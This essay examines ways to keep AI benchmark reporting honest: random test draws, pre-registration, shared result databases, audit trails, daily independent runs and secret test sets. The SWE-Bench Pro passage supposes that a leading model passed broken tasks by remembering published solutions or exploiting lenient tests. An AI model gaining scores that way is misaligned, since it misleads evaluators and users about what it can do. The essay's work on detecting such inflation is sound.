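Benchmarking can be expensive. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one run of the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard, with nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000. That is about $500 for each model on each benchmark. It also cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

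The table applies the $500 figure to a suite of 40 benchmarks. It assumes the model's true scores have a standard deviation of 20.6 points, as in the five-benchmark example, and ignores item noise. The last column is for a difference estimate that uses the developer's published scores in place of an older model's. It assumes the gaps between the published and independent scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

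| Benchmarks drawn | Cost | Standard error of the suite mean | Standard error when correcting published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | $2,500 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | $5,000 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | $10,000 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 40 | $20,000 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator can therefore learn little about a model's performance on a varied suite from a few randomly drawn tests alone. These tests are much more useful for checking a developer's full table of scores, because the evaluator then has to estimate only how far those scores are off. I think this is the most practical use of random selection, since the developer pays for most of the testing and an outsider repeats only a small part of it. It requires the developer to publish scores for the whole suite, which companies don't currently do.

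### Registering tests in advance

A developer could instead announce which benchmarks it will run and how it will score them, then run them itself. Medical researchers have for years entered clinical trials in public registries before starting them. A trial measures many outcomes, and the researchers name the primary one in the registry, so readers can see whether the researchers later switched to a more favourable one.

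Many trials changed their primary outcome even after registering it. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Only 147 had been adequately registered, and 46 of these (31%) reported a primary outcome that differed in some way from the registered one. The researchers could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

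A later project, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals as they came out. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and added 5.4 new outcomes without saying so. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

Registration may still have helped. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit in the primary outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, including the treatments that the comparison groups already received, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

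Registration would probably work less well for AI benchmarks than for clinical trials. A trial takes years and needs patients, so researchers can't easily run it in secret before they register it, but a developer can run a benchmark overnight and then register only the tests its model did well on. Withholding the test data prevents this, because the developer can't run the test before NIST does.

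### Shared records

Other proposals are meant to make published results easier to check. Every Eval Ever is a public database of benchmark results with a common format for recording who ran a test, which model and settings they used, and how to interpret the score. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the database already covers about 2,200 benchmarks, many of which are variations on popular ones.

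Nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it, and if two results conflict, both stay visible. That would make it harder for a developer to replace an embarrassing score with a better one. But contributors can leave fields blank. They gave the temperature setting less than 25% of the time and named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time. These gaps matter because scores for what seems to be the same evaluation can differ by as much as 20 points.

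The database can't include a result that nobody submits. It helps against selective reporting mainly when outsiders add their own results for the same model. It could also save money, since the team estimates that reproducing its contents would cost up to $370,000.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests assume, what its makers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too.

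His main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024 and stopped recommending in February 2026. OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July it found that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public part were broken and withdrew that recommendation too, but it didn't publish which tasks were broken.

The best score on that public part had risen to 80.3%. Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so even if the model with that score solved all of them, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered the published solutions or passed tests that were too lenient. If outsiders had the list of broken tasks, they could investigate this and calculate a score on the sound ones.

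With an audit trail, readers could judge how far to trust a score on one benchmark. They could not learn from it how many other benchmarks the developer ran, so an audit trail complements a random draw but can't replace one.

### Daily runs by outsiders

Outsiders can also run the tests and publish all the results. GardenBench has about 100 everyday tasks, such as recognising images and extracting information. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run it once a day on models from seven companies and post the results on a public dashboard. A full run costs less than $50.

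The developers don't choose the tasks, the set-up or the day, and they can't withdraw a score. Daily runs can also detect changes after a launch. In a trial in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI then reported that it had changed the model.

Between 17 and 31 August, the three best models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) often swapped places. This could happen even if none of them changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and gets the same result every day on the other 85. Its daily score then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from inconsistency alone, and the gap between two such models has a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging over the 15 days reduces the gap's standard deviation to about 0.8 points, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only about 100 tasks, which stay the same every day.

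### Hidden questions

Any test that outsiders run repeatedly can leak. A company that serves its own model can see the prompts, so an evaluator who sends it secret questions may be revealing them. NIST can avoid this if it runs the model in its own closed environment, but the organisation that supplied the data still has a copy. If that organisation also develops models, it has to keep the questions out of its training data. A random draw doesn't help with leaks, since a model trained on the whole suite will do well on whichever part is drawn.

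Another reason to keep tests of dangerous abilities secret is that their questions could help someone do harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it with NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, and the questions are withheld from developers. Scale reports that the roughly 30 models it tested averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%.

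Readers have to trust Scale and NIST that the questions are sound. An evaluator could still publish the number of questions, the scoring rule and every model's score without revealing the questions. A random draw could also select from a numbered list of secret tests. Governments sometimes disclose less than this. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

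### A fair test of the wrong thing

A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient notes would learn little from scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks, even if the benchmarks were drawn at random from a suite. Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), starts from the observation that requirements and evaluation methods vary widely between fields.

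The hospital would do better with a test on its own notes, even though it chose that test deliberately. That choice isn't a problem if the hospital makes it before seeing any scores and compares all the candidate models in the same way. AITE could eventually combine the two aims, because an organisation can supply its own data and have NIST test leading models on it. For now, NIST is accepting only a very limited number of new tests.

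### What the law requires

No major AI law in force appears to require developers to publish every benchmark result. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must document their evaluation strategies and results and give them to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish them. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover ordinary benchmarks, and the summaries can leave out individual results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary.

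Medicine does have such a law. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, usually within a year of completing the trial. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. The law allows fines for late reporting, but the regulator had not yet imposed any.
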